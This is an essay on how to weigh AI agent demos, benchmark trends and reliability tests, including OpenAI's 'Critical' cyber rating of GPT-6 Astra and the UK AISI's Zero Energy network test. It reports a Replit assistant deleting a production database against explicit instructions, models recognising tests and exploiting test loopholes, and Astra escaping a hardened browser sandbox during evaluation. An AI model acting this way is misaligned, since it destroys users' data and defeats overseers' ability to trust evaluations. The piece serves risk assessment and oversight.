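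The formula roughly fits what happened on SWE-bench. Devin's score at launch converts to about 29% on the Verified subset, and the best score about 20 months later was 80.9%. On this curve, that rise equals about four doublings, or one every five months, which falls between Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and for early 2025. But one flawed benchmark and a rough conversion can't confirm the method, and the 99% rows are extrapolated well beyond the data.

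A video doesn't provide either of the two inputs. Someone who sees an agent succeed once doesn't know whether to start from the 15% row or the 50% row, and at the slower speed, that choice changes the time needed to reach 80% by almost two years.

### Grading a demo by what people can check

| What outsiders have | What they can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A video only | The task may be possible, if the success is real |
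| The finished work | Whether it runs, and how good it is |
| The number of attempts and human interventions | A rough success rate and cost, if the vendor counted honestly |
| A chance to rerun it | Whether it works when the vendor isn't choosing the run |
| Results on tasks that outsiders chose | How the agent does on work that nobody picked to suit it |

A vendor can offer some of these without the others. Cognition offered most of them with its SWE-bench report, but gave outsiders no way to rerun Devin. Cursor released its browser's code, but not a version that compiled.

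The next table grades three pieces of evidence. It assumes a forecaster who initially gave each claim a 20% chance and thought a fast and a slow timeline equally likely. The strengths assigned to the two demos are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Can it be done? | How often? | Cost and help | When routine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork video | 20% to 33%, only for getting the model running | No change | No change | No change |
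| C compiler | 20% to 83% | Hardly any change | About $20,000, plus uncounted human time | 50% to 67% for the fast timeline |
| METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, for tasks in the suite | 20% to about 58% for a tidy eight-hour task | Little | The main evidence, for tidy software tasks |

The Upwork video supports the modest claim that an agent could get somebody else's vision model running, with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. That is the figure given earlier for the case where half of the vendors without a capability could still make a convincing clip. The video is no evidence that agents could complete paid Upwork jobs, because it didn't show one being completed. Brown's critique should therefore have returned forecasts about paid work to their pre-launch level, but no lower. It was also a good reason to ask for more than a video the next time Cognition announced something.

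The compiler gets 20 to 1 because anyone could download and try the code, so a fake would probably have been exposed within days. That ratio applies only to the narrow claim that a team of agents can write a large program when given an exact specification and excellent tests. Carlini's bill doesn't include his own work on those tests. The shift on timing is based on a very short trend, in which earlier Claude models failed at the same project when Carlini gave it to them.

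Of the three figures, only METR's can justify a large change to a forecast of success rates. With a horizon of 12 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 58%. METR's margin of error is wide, so the chance could be anywhere from 42% to 85%. If the forecast is about work that a demanding maintainer would accept, it is fair to halve the 58% to about 30%, although the evidence for halving comes from much shorter tasks. The horizon is nearly useless for forecasting success at redesigning a bathroom.

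### Stories, trends and reliability tests

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Answer.AI's team writes that social media excitement and company valuations have little to do with usefulness, and that the most reliable signal is "detailed stories of users shipping products and services".

Such stories can reveal failures that a benchmark excludes by design. The team once asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying, and invented features that Railway doesn't have. An agent that can't recognise an impossible request is expensive to employ, but SWE-bench can't test for this failure because its builders kept only issues that somebody had already fixed.

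Users' stories are weaker evidence of how fast agents work and how often they succeed. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged whether AI had sped them up, so a user's general impression of time saved is weak evidence, even if the user shipped something. People who shipped are also a selected group, and their stories can come months after a launch. The most informative part of Answer.AI's account is the appendix, which lists all 20 tasks with their results. Forecasters should read user reports for details like these, especially the hours people spent and what they had to fix, and give less weight to the verdict.

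Others would ignore both stories and demos and extend the benchmark trends. This is usually the best starting point for the timing question, and the forecasters surveyed at the start of 2025 did respectably on most of the benchmarks. Trends are misleading when they rest on too few data points or reflect a one-time change. Both problems may have affected the lost bet on SWE-bench.

A trend also can't cover an ability that no test measures. Nobody had a trend line for programs that take a person months to write until MirrorCode came out, so in February 2026 the compiler was some of the best evidence available. A sensible default is to forecast from the trend and let a well-documented demo change the forecast mainly for abilities beyond what existing tests can measure.

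Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors object that trends in average scores leave out reliability. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed the names and formats of data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its own work.

Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many had more trouble when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, even though a person would find that easier to handle. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rates better than before. But on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, the models had not become noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were right, an ability users need if they want to check only the doubtful ones.

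One objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. This is partly true of consistency between runs. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use is at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0 at a 50% success rate, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. So consistency most needs separate measurement when success rates are in the middle of the range, as they are on a lot of real work.

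However, a highly accurate agent can still fail severely. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They recommend demanding more reliability as people supervise less. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work but unacceptable running alone. A forecast of when agents will do a job should therefore specify whether anyone will check their work. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability improved only slightly over two years, which is a reason to treat the waiting times above as optimistic, particularly for 99%.

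Their evidence is still fairly narrow. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors.

### Why a risk assessor should use a different rule

For a forecaster, an estimate that is ten points too high is as wrong as one that is ten points too low. But for someone assessing whether a model could help attack a power company, overestimating the model has very different consequences from underestimating it.

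Suppose a test costs $C$ and missing a dangerous ability costs $L$. Assume that the test would find the ability if it exists, and that finding it would avert the loss. Testing then pays once the probability of the ability exceeds

$$\frac{C}{L}$$

With $C=1$ and $L=20$, the threshold is 5%. An assessor who starts at 3% and sees a video with a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1 should move to 5.8%, which justifies the test. The same video would change a forecaster's estimate by less than three percentage points, and a buyer could reasonably ignore it.

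The threshold depends heavily on how good the test is and how large the loss would be. If there is only a 50% chance that testing would find the ability in time to prevent the loss, the threshold doubles to 10% and the video no longer justifies a test. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the test, the threshold is 0.1%, and the assessor should run the test whether or not anyone has released a video. Weak demos change the decision only when the assessor was already close to the threshold. Otherwise they mainly help the assessor decide what to test first.

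A failed demo seldom changes the decision in the other direction. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an ability exists, and a public failure is 0.8 times as likely if it exists as if it doesn't. The failure lowers the estimate to 8.2%, still above 5%. Debunking a demo removes evidence for the ability without adding any against it.

The obvious objection to such a low threshold is that it will produce many false alarms. Vendors have a reason to advertise frightening abilities, because those abilities also make a model look impressive. Testers have limited time, so each test they run leaves less time for others. A false alarm could also hold back a useful product or persuade people to ignore the next warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive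 data can leave society exposed.

False alarms can go into the calculation. If the test wrongly reports a danger with probability $f$, and each such mistake costs $F$, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{C+fF}{L+fF}$$

With a 10% false alarm rate and a cost of 5 per false alarm, the threshold rises from 5% to 7.3%. Even if a false alarm costs as much as a missed danger, the threshold is only about 14%. That increase would rule out testing based on the weak video above, but the threshold would still be far below the confidence most people would want before restricting a product.

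A positive result doesn't have to lead straight to a restriction. Suppose a quick screening test detects a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If 5% of the models screened have the ability, only about a third of the alarms will be correct. An alarm would then be a good reason to run a longer test, but not to impose a ban.

Companies have already acted on incomplete evidence about danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

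### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The best recent example of a vendor's claim leading to an outside test comes from hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

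OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the rating in early September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the evidence. OpenAI worried that models had seen the public benchmarks, so it built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate testing led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

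Outsiders would have struggled to repeat this, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. But the rating brought tighter controls, including monitoring of the model's full runs, so OpenAI had more to lose by exaggerating than Cognition did when it called Devin an engineer. The August announcement had already more than satisfied the testing rule.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On simulated network attacks, the model averaged 100%, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone looking at those two scores would have expected the models to be fairly similar.

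The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then gave both models a much harder test. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the institute's hardest so far. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak path planted for models to find.

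| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Two models that were six points apart on Irregular's easier simulations were as far apart as possible on this one. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

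The result answers most of the four questions for this network. The models can break in nearly every time without human help, and it costs a few hundred dollars. Twelve successes in twelve runs would normally imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so that figure measures how repeatable the attack is and can't be applied to other companies' systems.

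Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes further limits. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Turning off the safeguards makes sense for a risk assessor, who has to consider what happens if somebody gets around them. The lack of defenders matters more, because the big improvement may not extend to avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

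The test also mostly covers one half of OpenAI's definition, carrying out an attack given a general goal. Success on a single simulated network can't establish that a model finds unknown flaws in "many" real critical systems, so "supports" is about the right word.

AISI's result and Irregular's don't necessarily conflict. Irregular's hardest targets may have been tougher than Zero Energy and may not have come with an accidental head start. But an assessor who had read Irregular's failed attacks as proof that Astra couldn't breach a hardened network would have been poorly prepared by December. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which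 describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

AISI's public confirmation came almost three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster loses little by waiting that long for better evidence, but a company deciding how quickly to fix its network could lose a great deal.

### What official guidance asks for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report adds that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed, which is another reason not to treat a reassuring result as proof that a model lacks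 them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a procedure, and one that doesn't require waiting for a demo. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers testing. Developers who sign agree to run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a given amount of training, and to test further depending on the results. This addresses false alarms in much the same way as the quick screen followed by a longer test. Developers must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the next risk tier, and under the chapter's precautionary principle they should extrapolate current trends where the data are incomplete.

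The final version of the Code also kept a requirement for independent external evaluation, despite earlier discussion of dropping it, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says a developer can skip this evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

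The second exemption looks risky because the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would look comparable on a test where they scored 94% and 100%, and Zero Energy showed how misleading that similarity can be. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission could not begin enforcement until August 2026.

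Even when outsiders do the testing, developers mostly set the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators get access at the developer's discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

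*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for this kind of access because outsiders who only query a finished model can't examine a company's internal systems. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026 and worked with Redwood Research on another at OpenAI in July and August. Both were short, used only a few evaluators and looked at a narrow range of activity. With wider access, an evaluator inside the company could also look up how many runs it discarded when making a launch video, which viewers can't tell from the video itself.
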